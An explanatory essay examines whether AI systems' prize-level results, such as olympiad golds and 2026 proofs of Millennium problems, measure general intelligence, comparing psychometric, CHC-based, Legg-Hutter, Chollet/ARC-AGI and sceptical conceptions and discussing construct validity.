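# Whether Machine Achievement in Expert Prizes Can Measure General Intelligence

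## The prizes, the record of machines, and the argument drawn from it

An expert prize is an award, bounty or honour that a field gives for work at or near its highest level, such as an Olympiad medal, a Nobel Prize or one of the million-dollar rewards offered for a few famous mathematical problems. Until recently, only people could do the work that these prizes reward. In 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems reached gold-medal scores at the world's leading school mathematics contest, and in 2026 they settled open research problems, including one that had stood since 1859.

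Many people take these results to mean that machines now have, or nearly have, general intelligence, which is the ability to do well at many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. A machine with this ability at about the human level would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others reply that a machine can excel at mathematics but do little else well. The dispute concerns both the machines and the prizes, which reward quite different things.

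Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. An agent is a program, usually built around such a model, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In formal verification, a computer program such as Lean checks every step of a proof and rejects any that does not follow from fixed logical rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes a project that combined all three, in which the AI company's model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, turned a famous human proof into 13 million lines that Lean could check.

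### Five kinds of yardstick

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the best-known timed contest. Contestants, all under 20, write full proofs for six problems over two days, with three problems in each four-and-a-half-hour session and up to seven points for each problem. About half of them win medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so a gold medal measures rank among that year's contestants more than any fixed level of mathematics. The nearest equivalent for university students is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams race to write programs that pass hidden tests. In both contests the organisers already know the answers, and contestants need speed and ingenuity with known tools, which is quite different from doing research. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Scientific American's *AI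 Took on the Math Olympiad* that a problem at the frontier can take nine years, while the olympiad takes nine hours. She quotes her colleague Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and "was in no position to help" the research mathematicians there.

Bounties on open problems have no time limit. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems that had gone unsolved for years, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered a million dollars for each. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) require a complete solution in a reputable, normally refereed, publication. The solution must then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians before a committee examines it. The money goes to a "person", and the institute may include earlier authors if the solution depends crucially on their insights. The rules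 contain nothing about how long the solver took or what else the solver can do. A bounty rewards one result, but the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) ties the prizes to both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

Honours for discovery, such as the Nobel Prizes and the Fields Medal in mathematics, depend on a committee's judgement that a piece of work matters, and its importance can take decades to become clear. AI has already figured in these honours, but the laureates were people. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in physics, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the chemistry prize (He, 2025, in *Mathematics*). The Nobel Turing Challenge, a research programme, aims to build a machine that can make Nobel-level discoveries itself.

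In the arts, juries compare entries by taste, so two good juries can disagree without either being wrong. The arts have no equivalent of a mathematical proof, which a stranger can check. Alex Wei, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's olympiad result, gave this as a reason for working on mathematics. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), he remarks that readers agree more easily about a proof than about a poem.

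Professional exams are prizes only in a loose sense. A bar or medical licensing exam samples a syllabus and sets a pass mark for entry to a profession. It covers expert-level tasks, meaning tasks that normally take a trained specialist, but it does not identify the best candidate. Expert benchmarks do a similar job for machines. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the more demanding is First Proof, a set of ten mathematical problems that the models had not seen. In June 2026 the best model scored six out of ten, short of what top mathematicians could do, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), but that result was soon out of date.

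### The record to December 2026

At the 2024 IMO a Google system solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score, but needed two to three days. A year later OpenAI's model worked through the same two sessions as the students, without tools or internet access, and solved five. Its 35 points out of 42 were the lowest gold-medal score, and 26 of the 630 students did better, according to Scientific American. Google DeepMind also scored 35, which the IMO's president confirmed in SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). Later in 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, where the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. In July 2026 systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect IMO scores. Seven of the 666 human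 contestants did too, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

By then machines were also solving open problems. The newsletter Understanding AI dates the start of this run to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, followed in July (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In September OpenAI settled the Millennium problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its proof, which Scientific American described as certified in Lean, shows that the equations sometimes give a fluid infinite speed.

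On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code states the right theorem and proves it. Maier (2026) observed in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end. Before 2026, only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

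Machines have so far produced prize-level results, but none has received any of these prizes. The olympiad scores are unofficial, because only students can enter. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided what to do about the million-dollar Riemann prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The present rules require two years of scrutiny after publication, so no award for either 2026 proof could come before late 2028.

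### From the result to intelligence

Commentators have moved quickly from these results to claims about intelligence. A week after the Riemann proof the mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, predicted that people would remember it as the moment AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Bridson has gone beyond mathematics. In his view people should no longer underrate AI beside humans in raw intellectual ability, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli report on the BBC interview. Neither of them spells out the steps in between, or claims outright that the machines have general intelligence. Someone who did want to claim it would need something like this:

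(1) The machine produced a prize-level result.

(2) In people, such results are strong evidence of general intelligence.

(3) What the result shows about a person it also shows about a machine.

Therefore the machine has general intelligence.

The premises do not support the conclusion as stated. Even if evidence that is strong for a person is equally strong for a machine, it follows only that there is strong evidence of the machine's general intelligence, not that the machine has it. Even that weaker conclusion would be striking, but the premises may not support it.

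The problem with premise (1) is the word "produced". Riehl notes that AI systems at the olympiad often generate many solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which is like letting several students work separately and hand in the best script. She also quotes the IMO's president, who said in 2025 that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether any person had helped. Lean does not solve this problem, because it can certify that a proof is correct but not who or what wrote it.

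Premise (2) is about people, and it is easy to accept too quickly. Olympiad medallists are obviously good at something. Whether they also tend to be good at many unfamiliar kinds of task is a question for psychology, and a reader can't settle it from having met only clever medallists.

People disagree most sharply about premise (3), the step from people to machines. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a great achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering. She is arguing that the proof is not really mathematics, but her comparison works just as well against (3). Reaching the summit shows that a climber has strong legs and lungs, but it doesn't show this about someone who arrives by helicopter. Understanding AI raises a similar possibility, without endorsing it,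 that AI models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Defenders of the step can reasonably reply that the winning machines are general-purpose systems. Nobody should infer general intelligence from the victories of a chess computer, which does only one thing. But OpenAI entered the 2025 olympiad with a general-purpose reasoning model, and Nature reported in 2026 that many of AI's advances in mathematics have come from systems based on general-purpose language models, without any special mathematical training. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu adds that proofs resemble the loosely specified work people want done elsewhere, because a long proof can be mostly right, or right but clumsy, whereas a numerical answer is simple to check. This makes it more plausible that the skill carries over, but it isn't evidence that it does, since Wei and Hsu were describing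 what they hoped the methods would do outside mathematics.

### Sign, criterion and measure

People who say that a prize "shows" general intelligence may mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the prize is a sign of general intelligence. Write G for "the system has general intelligence" and R for "the system produced the result". R is a sign of G if the result is likelier from a system that has general intelligence than from one that lacks it (P(R | G) > P(R | not G)). The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the result should change anyone's opinion, because the odds on G after seeing the result equal the odds before, multiplied by that ratio. To take invented figures, suppose someone starts at one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks the result three times likelier from a generally intelligent system.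 The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. The disagreement is about the size of the ratio. Anyone who accepts (2) thinks it is large for people. For machines, the difficulty is with P(R | not G), the chance that a system without general intelligence would have produced the result anyway. If a developer could reach the same result by training a system only on mathematics, the ratio might be close to 1, and the prize would be very weak evidence of general intelligence.

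Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post that Understanding AI quotes. He seems to have had a sign in mind rather than a measure, since a canary warns of gas without showing how much there is.

A sufficient criterion is much more demanding, because everything that meets it must have general intelligence. One counterexample refutes it, such as a system that wins the prize and then fails at ordinary tasks of an unfamiliar kind. Even if winning were sufficient, a machine's failure to win would not show that it lacked general intelligence. Most people have general intelligence and will never win an expert prize, and the 659 students who missed full marks in Shanghai in 2026 did not thereby show that they lacked it.

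Finally, one might treat the prize as a measure that ranks systems by how much general intelligence they have. Wei comes close to this when he traces progress by how long a problem takes a skilled person, from a second or two for grade-school arithmetic to about ten minutes for a question on a national high-school contest and ninety minutes for an IMO problem. That is a real scale, but so far it measures only difficulty within mathematics. If the 2025 olympiad ranked contestants by general intelligence, it would put 26 teenagers above OpenAI's model and most of the other contestants below it, which would be a strange conclusion about either group.

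The olympiad also has a maximum score, which limits how well it can rank strong models. In 2026 the investor Deedy Das gave that year's problems to four leading models, and all four scored 42 out of 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents did the marking, so these scores are weaker evidence than the two that the organisers graded. But if the scores are right, the contest can no longer distinguish between those models. A bounty is even less useful for ranking because it has no score, and once somebody publishes a solution, later systems can learn from it.

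## What general intelligence is taken to mean

How strongly a prize supports the claim that a machine has general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have at least six conceptions of it between them, and a machine can meet one while clearly failing another.

An imaginary machine, called the prover, helps to distinguish the six conceptions. It finds proofs of famous theorems but cannot learn to drive a car in 20 hours of practice, about what a quick teenager needs. Its other abilities are unspecified for now, because on several of the conceptions they matter more than either the theorems or the driving.

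### A pattern in people's test scores

The oldest conception comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and later researchers found the same for almost any pair of mental tests. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by supposing that every score has two parts:

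score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here g is the general factor, which all the tests share, and sᵢ is the part specific to test i. The loading λᵢ is the weight of g in test i. If the scores are standardised and the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards, estimating the loadings from the observed correlations.

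The general factor, g, describes how people differ from one another. If everyone in a population had identical scores, there would be no correlations between tests and therefore no general factor, however clever everyone was. An individual's g score is only an estimate of their place within a population.

On this view, a prize is evidence about g in proportion to its loading on g. Suppose performance in a mathematics contest has a loading of 0.7. On the usual linear model, a contestant who scores four standard deviations above average in the contest would probably be about 2.8 standard deviations above average in g, which is still remarkable but much less so than the contest result.

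None of this carries over directly to the prover, because the loading describes only the people it was estimated from. Researchers can look for a general factor in a population of AI models instead, but that would only compare the prover with other models, and the best of a weak population may still be weak. A strict follower of Spearman should say that asking whether the prover has general intelligence is incomplete without specifying a population to compare it with.

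### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Psychologists after Spearman kept the general factor but added more specific abilities beneath it. The best-known result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom.

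*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its definition for machines on the middle level. It defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for up to 10 percent of the score, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues took the list of abilities from psychology but left out the correlations between them and the general factor. They weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, not because data about people required it.

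"A Definition of AGI" scores AI models on ten abilities, each worth ten points. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, 57 percent. GPT-5 received all ten points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The later proofs of 2026 could not have raised its mathematics score, because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. A prize can therefore show at most that a machine deserves full marks on one or two of the ten abilities.

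Whether the prover is an AGI on this definition depends on why it can't learn to drive. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in the psychologists' list, so a prover that matched an educated adult in all ten of the definition's abilities would score 100 percent even if it steered too clumsily to control a car. But if it fails because each morning it has forgotten the previous day's lesson, it cannot store long-term memories, so it loses ten points and is not an AGI.

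The exclusion of physical skill is a choice, and others have chosen differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its domains from CHC theory, but gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight:

generality = 0.5 × (average of the cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. A machine with perfect cognition and no sensorimotor ability gets 0.5 on this formula and 100 percent on the other. Both formulas are based on the same psychological theory, so we can't use the theory to choose between them.

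Critics have also objected to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent on processing speed and zero on memory storage. The speed adds nine points to its total, but he doubts that a system that can't retain new information between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that an average lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. If a system scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, its ordinary average is 90 percent, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, is zero.

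This objection counts against using the score to measure progress toward AGI, since a system at 90 percent may not be nine-tenths of the way there. But it doesn't affect the definition of AGI, because a total of 100 percent requires full marks in every area and so can't hide a missing ability.

### Enough breadth and depth

Requiring full marks in every area would be a strange standard to apply to people. A blind adult would lose the ten points for visual processing, and nobody concludes that blind people lack general intelligence. This does not refute Hendrycks and colleagues, who were defining a kind of machine rather than a human trait, but it does suggest that having general intelligence is different from scoring 100 percent.

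*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), defines general intelligence more loosely, as a sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. Breadth means competence in several domains, such as language, mathematics, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Ordinary people set the standard for "sufficient". They have general intelligence if anything does, so a test that most of them would fail cannot be a requirement for it.

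Under that rule, general intelligence can't require perfection, because people make mistakes, or mastery of every field, because no individual has it. It can't require an expert prize either. If the rule is right, a prize is good evidence of far more depth in one domain than general intelligence requires, but it is little evidence of breadth.

The prover's trouble with cars also matters less than it first seems, because plenty of intelligent people never learn to drive, and some could not learn however long they practised. Whether the prover passes therefore depends on what else it can do. It fails if it can only produce formal proofs, because it then has depth without breadth, but it probably passes if it can also hold a conversation, explain a contract and plan a journey. Chen and colleagues think that current language models pass, though that conclusion rests on an argument about evidence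 as well as on the definition.

The definition draws no sharp line, so two people could agree on every fact about the prover and still disagree about whether its abilities are broad enough. Chen and colleagues can fairly reply that ordinary talk of human intelligence draws no sharp line either. But the definition leaves borderline cases undecided, and the prover, whose abilities are so uneven, is likely to be one.

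A more serious worry is that every clear case of general intelligence among people may include the ability to learn new skills from modest amounts of practice. If so, the prover's failure matters after all. General intelligence doesn't require driving, but a machine that could learn nothing in 20 hours would lack something that all the clear cases have. The example doesn't settle whether the prover can't learn any new skill in that time or just can't learn to drive.

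### Success averaged over every environment

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not refer to people at all. They first boiled down some 70 existing definitions into a single sentence, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned that sentence into a formula:

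Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect over its whole time in μ, so reward it misses while learning lowers V.

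K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simple environments more weight. The weight is 1/1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit program and about one in a million for one with a 20-bit program. With a suitable coding of programs, the weights add up to at most 1, so Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, lies between 0 and 1.

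Under this formula, proving the Riemann hypothesis can be treated as an environment that rewards the agent for submitting a correct proof. Even a compact proof checker would surely take more than 1,000 bits to write down, and at 1,000 bits the environment's weight is already less than one part in 10^300. A proof would therefore add nothing detectable to a machine's universal intelligence. A realistic road simulation needs a far longer program, so failing to drive would subtract even less.

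Nearly all of the weight falls on environments so simple that nobody would offer a prize for them, such as one in which the agent must notice that the reward alternates between two buttons. The prover scores well if it learns quickly from rewards in a great many of these, and badly if its failure on the road reflects a general slowness to learn by acting. A prize is at best an indirect sign of which is the case. The formula also has no threshold above which an agent counts as generally intelligent, so it could show at most that the prover has more or less universal intelligence than another agent.

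Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this defense. The rejection seems right for this purpose, because although Occam's razor may be good advice for an agent guessing which environment it is in, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is what people mean, or should mean, by intelligence. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the programs, and a contrived choice of language can give almost any environment a short program.

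No procedure can compute K exactly for every environment, which also makes the definition hard to apply. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates the sum by running agents in a random sample of small programs. Legg and Veness concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The definition has remained mainly a theoretical standard, and its most useful legacy may be the reminder that somebody has to choose the weights for any average over tasks.

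### Efficiency in acquiring skill

All the conceptions so far allow a machine to earn credit simply by performing well. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks this is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by building the answers in or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill is the product, and intelligence is the process that produces it. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Leaving out some weights, and an average over different courses of training, his formula comes to this:

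intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution goes beyond what the training situations contain. Priors are the task-relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. If two systems start with equal knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent, although they would do equally well in a tournament.

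On this view, a prize recognizes the outcome without accounting for how much material the system learned from. The prover would win the same medal whether it had reasoned far beyond a few textbooks or trained on nearly everything mathematicians have ever written. The first would be strong evidence of intelligence, and the second would be much weaker evidence.

As a test, twenty hours of driving lessons fix the amount of experience but not the priors. A teenager starts the first lesson with some 16 years' practice in seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. A machine that failed after 20 hours with none of that background might still be an efficient learner by Chollet's formula. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit he co-founded, has a simpler standard for AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The prover fails that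 standard regardless of the theorems it proves or the background it lacks.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. This doubt seems reasonable, because someone who learned slowly for 40 years and now understands a great deal is not obviously less intelligent than a quick beginner.

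### The ARC-AGI tests

With his 2019 paper, Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, so knowing more facts about the world should not help. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, people spend about 30 seconds on one of the original puzzles and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025 and chains several rules together.

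ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 people on 135 games, and that people with no instructions solved all of the games.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few moves a player makes. For each level, the scorers take the number of moves made by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divide it by the machine's number, square the result and cap it at 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Because of the squaring, a machine that needs 100 moves where that player needed 10 gets 1 percent for the level instead of 10 percent.

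Scores have risen faster with each version of ARC-AGI. Most of the figures below come from the foundation's own paper and ARC Prize's leaderboard. The early ARC-AGI-2 result comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), and the standard-setup scores for November come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's settings |
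|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best competition entry | about 20% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | – | – | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium) | – | 3.0% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | – | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
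| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The average member of the public scores 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In the foundation's 2026 competition, where entries must run offline, four teams passed 85 percent on it and the winner reached 91.25 percent.

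The same model's scores in the last two columns can differ by 30 points or more because the two setups handle memory differently. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and a person who had to forget most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The developer's settings preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these, which any customer can use, but rules out software made for the benchmark.

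In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol came close to being a real example of the prover. It had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8 percent on games that untrained people can solve. This seemed to be a counterexample to the view that solving a famous problem is sufficient for general intelligence in Chollet's sense. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3 percent after the company turned on two settings. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn had been an inability to remember. The new score was still well below the human standard, so the counterexample was weaker than it had seemed, but it remained.

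Critics of language models had long offered puzzles like those in ARC-AGI as something the models could not do. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* could still argue that a system might beat an educated adult on tasks that need knowledge yet score near the bottom on ARC-AGI. By September, the best models were scoring near the top. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

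A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't yet show that it has general intelligence as Chollet defines it, because the score leaves out most of the denominator in his formula. It counts the moves a model makes in a game but not what the model learned in training, and developers can train on millions of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they never mentioned ARC-AGI or explained which number stood for which colour, but the model used the right colour code in its reasoning.

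There are hints of the same problem with the games. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format had become public, nearly quadrupled the official record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that gain with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of the same type, but they come from one private benchmark and don't show what Anthropic's training data contained.

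*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more basic objection that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The foundation partly agrees. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it told the press that a perfect score would not prove AGI because its games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. It plans to test invention with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

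Still, on Chollet's conception of intelligence, the scores are better evidence than any mathematical prize could be. The scored games were new to the models, the models had to discover the goals themselves, and anyone who attributes the scores to training has to explain why the models played more efficiently than most people. The scores support the claim that the best models learn short puzzle games at least as efficiently as people do. They don't show whether such a model could learn to drive in 20 hours, since driving is very different from a turn-based grid game.

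### Whether there is one thing to measure

So far everyone has assumed that general intelligence is something a system can have, at least to some degree. Doubts about this are almost as old as Spearman's theory. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities of equal importance, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 36, and their scores will correlate at about 0.6 (36 ÷ 60). Factor analysis will find a general factor, but it will reflect only the overlap in the abilities that the tests draw on. The statistical pattern is therefore real, but it isn't enough to infer a single underlying power.

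Dhar and colleagues extend this kind of doubt to machines. They separate the idea that a system should do well at many tasks, which they call generality, from the idea that a hidden property called intelligence explains why it does, which they call realism. They propose to keep the first and drop the second. A model's generality is then its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution Q:

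generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is how well model M does at task t, between 0 and 1. As evidence that intelligence tests mislead, they show that models which do better on ARC-AGI do not reliably do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weaker than they suggest. People may prefer an answer for its tone or length, so the mismatch could count against the votes as easily as against the test.

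Their main argument against realism imagines engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes a hidden "athletic intelligence", a list of numbers that determines performance in every sport. They argue that this engineer fails because no finite list can cover three such different sports, but by their own definition a list of three numbers would do, one for each sport. That form of realism is too easily satisfied to be worth refuting. The interesting claim is that very few numbers, perhaps only one, would predict performance on a great many tasks, which has to be tested empirically rather than by thought experiment.

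Giving up the word "intelligence" also changes surprisingly little. If Q favours simple tasks as Legg and Hutter's weights do, the formula for generality is essentially their formula for universal intelligence. Both are averages of performance, and neither requires a hidden property.

Two models with the same average may fail in very different places, one only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes spread along the scale. They consider a model more general when the spread is smaller, because its successes then cluster among the easier tasks before a clean decline. If difficulty means the effort people need for a task, the prover does badly on this measure. Its successes are scattered, since it completes tasks that generations of mathematicians could not and fails at one that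 most adults manage. A machine could then win a prize for the hardest problems and still have very low generality. Solving those problems would even lower its generality if it failed at many easier tasks.

This measure also has a flaw. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. Neither has any gaps, and the second can do everything the first can. Yet under Dhar and colleagues' formula, the first is eight times as general, because its successes cover a shorter stretch of the difficulty scale. The measure makes sense only for comparing models of similar capability, and there are few obvious ones to compare with the prover.

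A complete sceptic about general intelligence would decline to say whether the prover has it. On this view, the prover can prove theorems and can't learn to drive in 20 hours, and once its other successes and failures are known, there is no further fact about whether it is generally intelligent. The sceptic would therefore reject the conclusion of the argument from prize to intelligence, however good its premises are. Dhar and colleagues don't go that far. They would still ask how well the prover does on average over a wide range of tasks, including producing a prize-winning proof.

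## What makes an achievement a measure

Nobody can observe general intelligence directly in a person or a machine. People have to infer it from performance, and a prize records only one piece of performance. Psychologists call a quality that must be inferred a construct. The validity of a score is the degree to which evidence supports reading it as a measure of a given construct.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how such evidence builds up. In one example with invented figures, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but anyone who claims the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to address rival explanations. For instance, the test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the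 news. The anxiety explanation gains support if high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and if scores are unrelated to career aims, which would count against ambition.

Olympiad medals raise the same problem. A correlation can show that gold medallists tend to win more medals, but showing that a medal measures general intelligence also requires ruling out that it measures only mathematical skill or practice at contests. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adopts the view of later theorists that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the olympiad is a valid test without specifying what it is supposed to measure. It may be an excellent way to find young problem-solvers even if it is a poor way to find general intelligence.

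### Content, criterion and agreement with other tests

A test has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of the tasks it is meant to cover, so someone has to define those tasks and sample them systematically. The IMO does this reasonably well for contest mathematics, with problems drawn from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, but it is a very poor sample of all cognitive tasks. A Millennium problem isn't a fair sample even of mathematics, because everyone who had tried to solve any of the seven had failed when they were chosen.

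Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with or predicts an outcome outside the test, such as success at work. This is hard to check for prizes. A correlation requires both the score and the outcome to vary, so a study of winners alone can't produce one. There is also no agreed outcome that would settle whether a machine has general intelligence.

Cronbach and Meehl thought a test could be validated without a perfect criterion. Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale first gained trust because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgement. Later, when a test and a teacher disagreed about a child, psychologists believed the test. Prizes could perhaps serve as a similar rough standard for machines and help researchers find a better one. But the better standard would need further evidence, such as the thermometer provided when it gave nearly the same melting point for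 every sample of a material.

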